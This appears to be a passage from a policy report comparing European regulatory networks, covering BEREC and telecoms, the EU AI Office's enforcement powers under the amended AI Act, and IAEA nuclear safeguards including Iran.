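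BEREC (2026) warns that these provisions together could gradually turn it into a centralised agency. It says the present voting rule has never stopped it from adopting ambitious guidelines, and that protecting networks is primarily a national matter because the data are sensitive. It also fears that funding the new office from charges on spectrum and telephone numbers could leave some national regulators short of money.

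Both BEREC and the Commission have an interest in the outcome, but the consultants who studied BEREC for the Commission found the present arrangement largely effective and efficient. BEREC's worry about the office also has some basis, because whoever chairs a working group and drafts its papers can shape a decision long before anyone votes on it. The infrastructure plan would be a new EU task, so by itself it would only expand the centre's remit. Moving the drafting from national experts to the office's staff would centralise existing work, though less visibly.

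Governments are again reluctant. Digital Watch's *EU members raise concerns over the Digital Networks Act* reports that six want more room for national decisions, especially over radio frequencies. On 1 December 2026 ministers only took note of a progress report, according to TASR's *Ministerstvo*. The same day, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said governance was one of several subjects that still needed intensive talks (Infostart's *Uniós biztos*, 2026). The Parliament's lead negotiator on the bill had presented a draft report in October.

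### What explains the difference

Political scientists saw a pattern in such histories before the ECB began supervising banks. Mark Thatcher and David Coen's *Reshaping European Regulatory Space* (2008) described European regulation as evolving in small steps, in which governments set up a weak arrangement, its shortcomings become a reason for reform, and the next arrangement builds on it. David Levi-Faur's *Regulatory Networks and Regulatory Agencification* (2011) examined how agencies were replacing or absorbing networks of regulators. The agencies often kept much of the network inside them, as ESMA did when the national regulators became its board.

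Telecoms fits this account only in part. It went through the expected steps, with a group in 2002, BEREC and its office in 2009, wider tasks in 2018, and a stronger office in the current proposal. Levi-Faur's idea of a mixture of agency and network describes BEREC quite well. The account is right if it predicts only that some kind of agency will grow up around the network, but very few histories could prove that wrong. If it predicts that the network itself will become an agency, it has been wrong about telecoms for more than twenty years, during which legislators rejected two direct attempts to make that change.

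Banking is a difficult case for the opposite reason. The committee of national supervisors became an agency, the European Banking Authority, as expected, but the decisive change happened in one step and gave power to the European Central Bank instead.

Shared losses explain that jump better than gradual evolution does. Euro-area governments were about to take responsibility for one another's banks, and those likely to pay demanded control in return. Telecoms carried no comparable liability, since Finnish taxpayers do not have to rescue a Portuguese operator that fails. The 2008 crisis helped ESMA gain supervision of the rating agencies, but it created no common fund for failed stock exchanges, and ESMA's later gains have been slower and smaller.

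Cross-border business matters too, but it isn't sufficient. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom operated in many countries in 2007, yet the Commission's plan still failed. Their networks relied on local cables and masts and national frequency licences, which a national regulator could supervise well. A rating agency's grades, by contrast, are the same everywhere, so dividing their supervision among 27 authorities would make little sense. The Euronext group's campaign shows that cross-border firms can also support central supervision when they would rather deal with one supervisor than several.

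National authorities resisted in all three fields, so resistance alone does not explain why the results differ, though it does seem to explain the form they took. Opponents blocked the proposed telecoms authority, reduced ESMA's gains in 2019 and again in 2026, and obtained the size threshold in banking. National regulators had least to defend where the task was new. They were most successful where they already had staff, powers and an organisation of their own, and where no emergency required quick action.

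Three cases, each with several causes, are too few to measure how much each cause contributed. The treaties also mattered, because if they had not allowed governments to give supervisory tasks to the ECB, the crisis might have produced a stronger EBA, or just a promise of one.

### Size, shared losses and AI models

A threshold of €30 billion works because banks measure their assets under common accounting rules and a bank's size is a fair guide to the damage its failure would do. AI has no measure as good, since a small developer could adapt an open-weight model until it gave better help with chemical weapons than a much larger model. A network that divided models between a centre and national institutes by size would therefore need something like the ECB's right to take over supervision of a smaller bank, so that the centre could take over any model below the threshold that had alarming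 test results.

The joint teams would be easier to copy. Staff from A's and B's institutes could examine Heron together under a coordinator from C, who would have no national champion to protect. The team would still need access, which banks must give their supervisor or risk penalties and eventually their licence.

*Meroni* would create a problem for an EU agency with power over AI releases. The agency could probably order a delay when a model passed a danger threshold that the law defined precisely. But most governments have not defined such a threshold, and an agency that decided how much risk Europe should accept would be making policy. The EU's AI Office avoids this problem because it is part of the Commission.

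The main motive for centralising bank supervision, the sharing of losses, is also missing for AI. Countries that use Heron have no common fund to compensate one another if it causes harm, so country A does not pay when its lenient institute lets a dangerous model reach country B. A serious accident might persuade governments to share costs and control, but they would still need time. The euro area took 28 months to get from the leaders' agreement to the ECB's first day as supervisor, even though a crisis was under way and a suitable institution already existed.

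## The EU AI Office and the national AI authorities

The AI Office, which represents the EU in the institutes' network, has the powers of a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, so the legal limits on EU agencies do not apply to it. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, together with authorities in the 27 member states. In July 2026 a new law gave the Office some of the national authorities' powers, less than two years after the AI Act divided the work between them.

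### The division of 2024

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Heron is a general-purpose model. A system is a product built with a model, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The company that puts a model or a system on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Providers must document their models, and providers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Office can demand a provider's documents. If these leave doubts, it can test the model, with access to the source code if necessary, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then order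 the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, supplies much of the detail about testing. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the law's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

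National authorities supervise most AI systems. Each country must have at least one market surveillance authority, which enforces EU product rules there, including the AI Act. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help run a power grid.

The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The AI Office attends the Board's meetings and provides its secretariat, but has no vote.

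A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter class. The panel must give its reasons. The Office informs the Board and may then investigate, but is not required to.

### How countries organised their side

Governments could create a new AI authority or give the work to existing regulators. Spain set up a new agency, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies in September 2025. One mapping found that 67% of countries spread enforcement across existing sector authorities, as Ireland did.

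A medicines or transport regulator already knows its industry and has inspectors and legal powers. But dividing the work among many regulators also divides the few AI specialists a government can hire, and perhaps no regulator will be able to examine the model inside a product.

Countries were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the new law, gave these delays as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Technical standards for those systems were also late.

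### Which systems moved to the AI Office

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act. Under the 2024 version, the Office had the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. That version did not exclude the national authorities, so the Office and a national authority could both have investigated the same chatbot. The new Article 75(1) gives the Office exclusive competence over two groups of systems.

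Point (a) covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same undertaking as the model's developer (roughly, the same group of companies). Four kinds of system stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws listed in the Act's first annex, such as medical devices
- systems that protect critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic
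- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

The exception for banks is narrow, because point (a) does not cover a system that a bank builds on another company's model. A bank needs the exception only if its own group developed the model. The exception for justice is also limited. The Act puts systems for courts in the same category as systems meant to influence elections, but only the systems for courts stay with national authorities.

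Point (b) covers systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission under the Digital Services Act. Point (b) covers these systems regardless of who developed the model, and the four exceptions do not apply.

The Office has authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. So if a school uses Heron's chatbot to mark exams, the national authority oversees how the school uses the chatbot, while the Office oversees how the developer built it.

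### Four products built on Heron

If Heron's developer sells its own chatbot, the AI Office supervises both the model and, under Article 75(1)(a), the chatbot. If users in Portugal report that the chatbot manipulates vulnerable people, the Portuguese authority can pass its evidence to the Office but cannot order changes itself.

A recruitment firm with no ties to the developer then builds Heron into a hiring tool. The tool is outside point (a) because different companies developed the tool and the model. The market surveillance authority supervises the tool under Article 74, the Act's general rule, and the Office supervises only the model. If the authority cannot finish its investigation without information about Heron, it can ask the Office for it under Article 75(3). The Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

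The tool's supervisor could change even if the tool stayed the same. The Office would supervise it under point (a) if Heron's developer bought the recruitment firm, and under point (b) if the tool became part of a very large platform such as LinkedIn.

A search engine might also use Heron to summarise its results. If the Commission has designated the search engine as very large, the Office supervises the feature under Article 75(1)(b), regardless of who made the model. The Commission would first consult the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires from the search engine. A small search engine that licensed Heron would stay under national supervision.

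Finally, the developer might put Heron into a device that helps doctors read heart scans. The same company made the model and the system, but the exception in Article 75(1)(a)(i) applies, so the national authority for medical devices supervises the system, while the Office still supervises the model. A chatbot that only answers questions about health is not necessarily a medical device, so which body supervises a system may depend on what the developer says the product is for.

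These rules give each system one supervisor, but they can split a model's risks among several. If Heron tended to invent facts, the flaw could affect all four products, and the Office would have direct power over only the model and two of the products. It would need national authorities to tell it what they found in the hiring tool and the heart scanner.

### The right to an answer within four months

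Under the new Article 75(2a), a national authority that suspects a breach in a system the Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The authority must send the request through its country's single contact point for the AI Act. The request must name the provider or deployer and the rules it may have broken, and set out the facts and the authority's reasons for suspicion. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either announcing that it intends to use its powers or explaining why it will not.

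The deadline applies only to this reply. If the Portuguese authority complained about Heron's chatbot on 1 March, the Office would have until 1 July to say whether it would act, and any investigation could then take years. By July the developer might have replaced the version that prompted the complaint. If the Office agrees to act, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments and the outcome.

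The four-month deadline also does not cover every request. Under Article 75a(2), an authority can ask the Office to assess a matter based on a simpler suspicion, and the Office has no time limit for answering. Requests about the model itself come under Article 88, which does not set a four-month deadline either.

If the Office refuses to act, the national authority cannot take over the case. By contrast, ESMA's emergency power over short selling lets it step in if national authorities fail. A government could challenge the Office's refusal or silence before the EU's Court of Justice, but a judgment would probably come too late to affect a product that changes every few months.

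### What national authorities still do

The Office has no regional branches, so it depends on national authorities for local help. Under Article 75(1b), they must assist it with inspections and other enforcement in their territory. At the Office's request, they can also investigate on its behalf under their own national law. The Office can appoint national experts to work on a case, but only if their authority agrees. This could produce something like the ECB's joint teams, though the law does not require or fund permanent teams.

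National authorities also have a right to some information from the Office. The Office must notify a country's authority before it restricts or bans a system there, or withdraws or recalls it from the market, but the authority cannot block the decision. When the provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident to the Office, the Office must inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Other countries have no automatic right to that report, even if the incident happened there. If an investigation requires access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

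Some high-risk systems need an independent assessment before they go on sale. When the Office supervises such a system, it is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which are testing organisations authorised by member states. The provider pays these bodies directly. The Office is responsible for tests that other organisations carry out, somewhat as the EMA is, although notified bodies are often private companies.

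### Inspections, commitments and fines

Articles 75a to 75d set out how the Office investigates a system. It can begin with a simple request for information, which the company may ignore, but the company can be fined for a misleading answer. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer or face penalties. The Office can also order access to the system and require the company to keep relevant data and documents.

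The AI Office's officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission for these inspections. The judge can check that the proposed measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether the investigation is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful.

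A company can offer commitments during the investigation. For example, if Heron's developer promised to block a dangerous function of its chatbot, the Office could make that promise binding and close the case. It could reopen the case if the developer broke the promise, if the facts changed materially or if the developer had given incomplete or wrong information.

Otherwise the Office sends the company its preliminary findings. It can then declare a breach, order the company to correct it by a set date and impose a fine. For most breaches, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same as for models. For practices that the Act bans, it is 7% or €35 million, and for false or misleading information, 1% or €7.5 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €300 million for an ordinary breach and €700 million for a banned practice.

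A company that still refuses to comply can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for the same developer. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any of these penalties. The money goes to the general EU budget, so the Office earns nothing from fines, but it can recover the full cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules.

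### What the Commission asked for and what it got

The Commission proposed the transfer on 19 November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a draft of 12 February, shows the changes governments wanted before they settled their position for talks with Parliament. The Council and Parliament reached a deal on 6 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026).

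| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council draft of February | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between model and system | Same provider | Same provider or undertaking | Same provider or undertaking |
| Systems that stay national despite this link | Those in regulated products | Also critical infrastructure | Also certain systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions, and systems for courts |
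| The Office's enforcement powers | Commission defines them later | Mostly in the law; Commission adds details | In the law; Commission adds only procedural details |
| Notice to national authorities before a ban | No rule | Required | Required |
| National requests for action | No deadline | No deadline | Answer within four months |
| Start of the rules for high-risk systems | Commission decides when support is ready, up to a final date | Fixed dates | Fixed dates |
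| Real-world tests of AI in vehicles, aircraft and similar products | Agreements between countries and the Commission | National rules, which the Commission can review | National rules, which countries notify to the Commission |

The Commission got its main request, exclusive supervision of the two groups of systems. Governments even widened the first group to cover companies in the same undertaking. Under the Commission's wording, a developer might have avoided the Office's supervision by letting a subsidiary sell its chatbot.

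Legislators refused to let the Commission define its own enforcement powers. The proposal would have left inspections, procedures and fines largely to a later implementing act, a detailed measure that the Commission adopts under an existing law. The final text itself sets out the powers and the companies' rights of defence. The Commission can add rules only on matters such as time limits and access to case files.

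They also refused to let the Commission decide when the high-risk rules would start. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law made those deadlines the start dates. This gave companies certainty, but the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

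The proposal would have allowed the Commission to carry out pre-market assessments itself or delegate them. The final law requires it to delegate, so the Office cannot build its own testing laboratory for this purpose. The Commission also volunteered to give up some powers, including the power to make the code of practice for general-purpose models binding throughout the EU by an implementing act.

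The four-month rule and the exceptions for police, border authorities, financial institutions and courts appeared after the February draft, as governments completed their position and negotiated with Parliament. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council did so on 29 June.

### Reasons for the transfer

The Commission argued that a developer should deal with one supervisor, because several national authorities might reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. It also expected the Office to understand a system better after evaluating the model behind it. Countries were struggling to hire specialists, and the Commission thought a central team would free national authorities to concentrate on other systems.

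The European Parliament and Council give similar reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of the law. They cite "coherence, clarity and effectiveness" and the reach of the systems concerned. For large platforms, they add that the Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act and should be able to apply both laws consistently.

The argument about expertise is strongest for a chatbot built by the model's own developer, because most of what the chatbot does depends on the model, and a national authority would have to repeat much of the Office's work. The argument is weaker for an AI feature that a platform builds on someone else's model. In that case, the main argument for central supervision is the Commission's experience with platforms.

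The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million, but this includes many measures unrelated to the Office. It carried out no impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and wrote that there were no policy options it could usefully compare. That is hard to accept for the transfer, since the final law shows there were alternatives, such as different exceptions or a deadline for answering national requests.

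### Objections from governments and data protection authorities

Governments' changes show where they were least willing to give up control. They kept authority over systems closest to core state functions, such as policing and the courts, and over those where a sector regulator already had the expertise. They apparently objected less to giving up supervision of chatbots, which few national authorities had begun. The changes centralise legal authority, but national authorities mostly lost future work, since the high-risk rules had not yet started.

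The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They wanted a clear boundary between the AI Office and the Supervisor, who oversees AI systems used by EU institutions. They also wanted data protection authorities to help supervise regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems.

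The final law partly addresses both concerns. Recital 31 excludes the EU institutions' systems from the Office's competence, and the relevant data protection authorities must be involved whenever a sandbox uses personal data. The final text also keeps a guarantee, which the Council of the EU added in February, that the rules on sharing documents will not reduce the powers or independence of the authorities that protect fundamental rights.

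The Office's independence is a harder problem, because the Commission wants to increase the use of AI in Europe and also has to penalise companies that break the rules. It linked these aims when it proposed to pay for the extra enforcement staff from its Digital Europe programme, on the grounds that the changes would help accelerate the development and deployment of AI. This does not prove that the Office will be lenient, but a national authority with no role in promoting AI would not face the same conflict.

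Exclusive competence also removes a safeguard. Under the 2024 rules, a national authority might have noticed and acted on a danger that the Office had missed, but now it can only try to persuade the Office to look again.

### Staff and money

The Commission counted more than 125 staff at the AI Office in 2025, but many of them worked on research, innovation and policy. It estimated that the new tasks would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, about two per member state. It planned to move 15 people from other work and recruit 38. The 15 included lawyers and officials for enforcement, three people to run an EU sandbox from 2028 and two to manage computer systems.

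The proposal put the cost at about €11.9 million for 2026 and 2027 together. Much of this was to come from money the EU had already set aside for AI, so stronger enforcement would leave less for other AI programmes. The Commission pointed out that national governments would save money by no longer supervising these systems, but gave no figure.

The 53 posts were an estimate. The final law requires only that the Office receive "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. In the recitals, the Parliament and Council ask for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Commission's plan relied largely on contract staff, which may make it harder to keep specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

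### From the AI Act to the first powers

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on AI practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models apply; countries are due to name their authorities |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the transfer to the AI Office |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 enters into force |
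| 2 August 2026 | The Office can enforce the rules on models and on the systems under its supervision |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material apply; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply |

The new law took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the EU's pharmaceutical reform took more than three and a half years to reach its final vote in Parliament. The new law moved quickly partly because it postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026 even though the standards and many national authorities were not ready. Governments that disliked the transfer therefore had a strong reason not to delay the whole law.

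As of December 2026, the Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and many of the duties it will enforce do not yet apply. It can act on banned practices, transparency rules and the duties of model providers, but it cannot yet penalise the developer of a high-risk system for poor risk management. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

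It is too early to judge the Office by its fines. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the platform X, in December 2023 and did not impose a fine until two years later. In January 2026 it opened an investigation under the same law into Grok, the chatbot built into X, over sexualised images. The AI Act's new bans have given the Office another way to deal with such systems, but only since 2 December.

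By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the Office has enough powers and resources and whether to strengthen it. Because the Office is part of the Commission, this will be a self-assessment. By then the high-risk rules for most uses will have applied for only eight months, and those for regulated products will just be starting to apply.

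## The International Atomic Energy Agency and national nuclear authorities

The AI Office can enter a company's premises and call on the national police if the company resists, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have no police to call on because they are checking on governments.

The agency, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept them on all its peaceful nuclear material. The treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, the UK, France and China), though each has volunteered some facilities for inspection.

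### Who keeps the accounts and who checks them

Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and most of these follow the model in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Under this model, a national authority measures the country's nuclear material, keeps the accounts and reports changes to the agency every month. The agency's inspectors verify the accounts with their own measurements. They must make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily.

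Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If a stocktake finds 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. If the standard uncertainty is 2 kg, measurement error could easily explain that gap, but it could hardly explain a gap of 8 kg. The agency calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb.

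The agreement limits what inspectors can do. On routine inspections they may visit only agreed "strategic points", usually with a day to a week's notice. The state can object to any inspector the agency proposes. The agreement also caps inspection time at 50 days a year for each reactor, which is one-sixth of an inspector's working year. For a large plant that handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the cap is 30 × √E days a year, where E is the amount of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 600 days of inspection a year.

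If the state's information is inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection at other locations, but it needs the state's agreement. If they disagree, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states and can call on the state to act without delay.

The Board also judges compliance. If it finds that the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, it may report the state to the UN Security Council, even without proof of diversion. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, which are also the treaty's nuclear powers, can veto them.

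### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

For two decades inspectors concentrated on the material that states declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite its safeguards agreement. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly, but their checks on declared material had not been designed to find undeclared activity.

The agency could make some changes under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites. The IAEA explained that it needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, which a state signs in addition to its safeguards agreement. It is the standard text for states with comprehensive agreements, and those that sign must accept all its measures.

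A state with a protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, with two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection, and other declared locations with a day's notice. They can take swabs almost anywhere to look for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. The state may cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

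The protocol gave the agency a task that no national authority had held, so the agency's remit expanded without centralisation. But each state had to consent separately, and adoption has been slow. By June 2025, 28 years after the Board approved the protocol, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The 47 without one included Brazil and Argentina, which both enrich uranium.

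With a protocol in force, the agency can try to reach its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It reached that conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, according to an EU statement to the Board in June 2026. For most other states, it can conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, which is also the most it could have concluded about Iraq in 1990.

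### The dispute over the state-level approach

Under the older method, the number of inspections depended on the type of facility, so identical reactors in Canada and Libya would have had the same inspection schedule. From the early 1990s the agency's staff, known as the secretariat, began to consider each country's nuclear activities as a whole. They would work out the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and concentrate on the quickest. A country with one reactor and no way to reprocess its fuel might then need fewer visits.

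This gave the secretariat more discretion, and by 2012 many governments were uneasy about it. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that the secretariat kept changing its name for the reform, which confused some of them. They also wanted to know whether the agency's deep investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use everywhere.

Russia objected most persistently. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, its ambassador, Berdennikov (2014), argued that the old criteria had been hard to politicise because they were the same for every country. Under the new approach, he said, officials might inspect a country more heavily out of prejudice or reward a loyal one with fewer visits. He was especially worried about information from third parties, because intelligence services could feed the agency false allegations or use its inspectors to check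 their own reports. Russia had its own reasons to resist Western intelligence, but a government accused on secret evidence would still have trouble defending itself.

The General Conference of all member states asked for a report in 2012. The first one, the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), prompted so many questions that the secretariat held six technical meetings with governments and wrote a second, much longer one. In the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) and the conference resolution that followed, governments obtained these assurances:

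- the approach creates no new rights or obligations and does not reinterpret existing ones
- accounting for nuclear material, and verifying it on site, remain at the core of safeguards
- political considerations play no part in the assessment of a state
- the analysis of routes to a bomb deals with nuclear material and leaves out weapon design
- the approach cannot serve as a back door to the Additional Protocol's extra access
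- the agency consults each state on its plan, and the state has to agree to the practical arrangements for new measures on its territory

The secretariat kept control over which information it uses. Russia had wanted it to disclose the source of any outside information and defend that information's credibility before the Board. Russia had also asked for a complete list of the factors that distinguish one state from another, and for the Board to decide what happens when a state without a protocol cannot explain signs of secret activity. Berdennikov was still making all three requests in October 2014.

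Several of the assurances required little change from the secretariat, since it had always said that it was working within existing law. Governments' supervision of the method changed more. They had largely left the conduct of safeguards to the secretariat, but afterwards they expected regular reports and consultation.

Between 2019 and 2024 the secretariat revised its procedure so that analysts in different teams would reach consistent results. They now sort the routes by how long each would take: up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and from the European Commission helped set standard times for steps such as building a secret plant. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised method to 45 states. In almost all of them the expected number of inspections and other field visits stayed the same or fell, which gives little support to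 the fear of arbitrary increases. However, all 45 already had the broader conclusion, so they were the least likely to show such increases.

### Sharing inspections with Euratom

In the EU, the Euratom Treaty of 1957 made the European Commission responsible for checking that companies use nuclear material as they have declared. When the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states joined the NPT, they kept this inspection system and signed a joint agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, which took effect in 1977. Under it, the Commission reports to the IAEA on their behalf, much as a national authority does elsewhere.

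For years, inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom visited the same plants and often measured the same material, because neither organisation wanted to rely on the other's findings. This duplication tied up many of the IAEA's inspectors in countries that few people suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, and it became harder to justify after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

In April 1992 the two organisations agreed on a New Partnership Approach, whose principle was "one job, one person". If one inspector could do a task, the other organisation would not send a second to repeat it. They also began to share instruments, laboratory analysis and training. The IAEA still had to reach its own conclusion and needed enough evidence of its own to do so, so this was not mutual recognition of the kind that measurement institutes practise.

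The partnership left room for disagreement about who needed to be present at inspections. In the 2000s the Commission wanted fewer routine inspections and more audits of the companies' accounting systems. An audit can show that a plant keeps good records, but the IAEA also needed measurements of the material, so any measurement that Euratom stopped making could become extra work for the IAEA. The agency meanwhile came to rely more on random inspections at short notice, which lose much of their value if its inspectors have to wait for a Euratom inspector from Luxembourg.

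Shared technology has since made physical presence less important at some sites. The two organisations jointly developed software to review data from cameras and sensors, and in the year to June 2025 the agency approved it for more than 20 additional facilities. They are also preparing a system that will process data almost immediately at Finland's underground store for spent fuel.

### More tasks on a frozen budget

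The IAEA's members set its regular budget and fund it through compulsory contributions. Large contributors have long insisted on zero real growth, meaning the budget rises only with inflation. They held to this from the mid-1980s until 2003, when the Board agreed to an increase mainly for safeguards. The secret programme in Iraq, the Additional Protocol and the first state-level plans all came while the budget was frozen in real terms.

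The rule has since become stricter. The regular budget for 2025 was €442.1 million, with no real growth and a reduction equivalent to 27.9 full-time posts, according to the IAEA. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* keeps the same figure for 2026 under zero *nominal* growth, so the budget does not rise even with inflation. If costs rise by 2.5% a year, the agency can buy about €11 million less in the first year and €21 million less in the second. Verification usually takes nearly two-fifths of the budget, or roughly €170 million. The agency has had somewhat under 300 inspectors in recent years, and only 11 new ones completed its six-month introductory course in the year to June 2025.

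The IAEA does not receive even its frozen budget in full. The EU told the Board that €124.2 million was unpaid, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025. In June 2026, according to another EU statement, more than half the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors, and a liquidity crisis was looming.

Even so, the amount of material under safeguards rose by 14% in the five years to 2014, and 136 more facilities and other locations came under them. The agency has coped partly by using inspectors' time better. Cameras and sensors send data to Vienna, and software helps to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada. National laboratories do much of the chemical analysis. The agency has a network of 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, and tests their accuracy with regular comparisons.

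Voluntary contributions cover some of the rest. The head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, wrote in the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* that sustained outside support was "not optional". He was appealing to donors, but the agency's accounts of its equipment support his claim. The safeguards department owns cameras, seals and other items that cost more than €259 million, and it expects replacements from the late 2020s to cost more than contributions have covered in the past. According to the EU, the agency's internal auditors also warned that the frozen budget could fragment its work.

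A body can therefore gain tasks while its regular income stays flat, as the IAEA has for much of its history. But it has to find savings for each new task, and it comes to depend on a few governments that can choose what to fund. The state-level approach arose partly from the freeze, because an agency with enough inspectors would have had less reason to decide which countries needed fewer visits.

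### Iran closes the door

Iran has cooperated with the IAEA on and off for two decades. It applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and provisionally from 2016 to 2021 (IAEA, 2025). After 2021, inspectors still had access under the basic safeguards agreement.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency halted its inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, but he could not enforce it.

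In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed a deal in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi told the Board that November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board demanded information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo deal void the same day. These dates come from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a later IAEA report published by the Iranian news outlet Tabnak.

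The agency warned Iran in January 2026 that it would soon be unable to rule out diversion of nuclear material. Iran answered that military attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally impossible, according to the IAEA (2026). A new war began on 28 February, and strikes again hit nuclear sites. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

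The most worrying material is about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, the agency's estimate from before the first attacks. It contains some 264 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The agency's "significant quantity" of that isotope, the amount at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, is 25 kg. Iran may have moved this stock, or it may lie under rubble. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA states that it cannot conclude that there has been no diversion, though it does not accuse Iran of diverting the stock.

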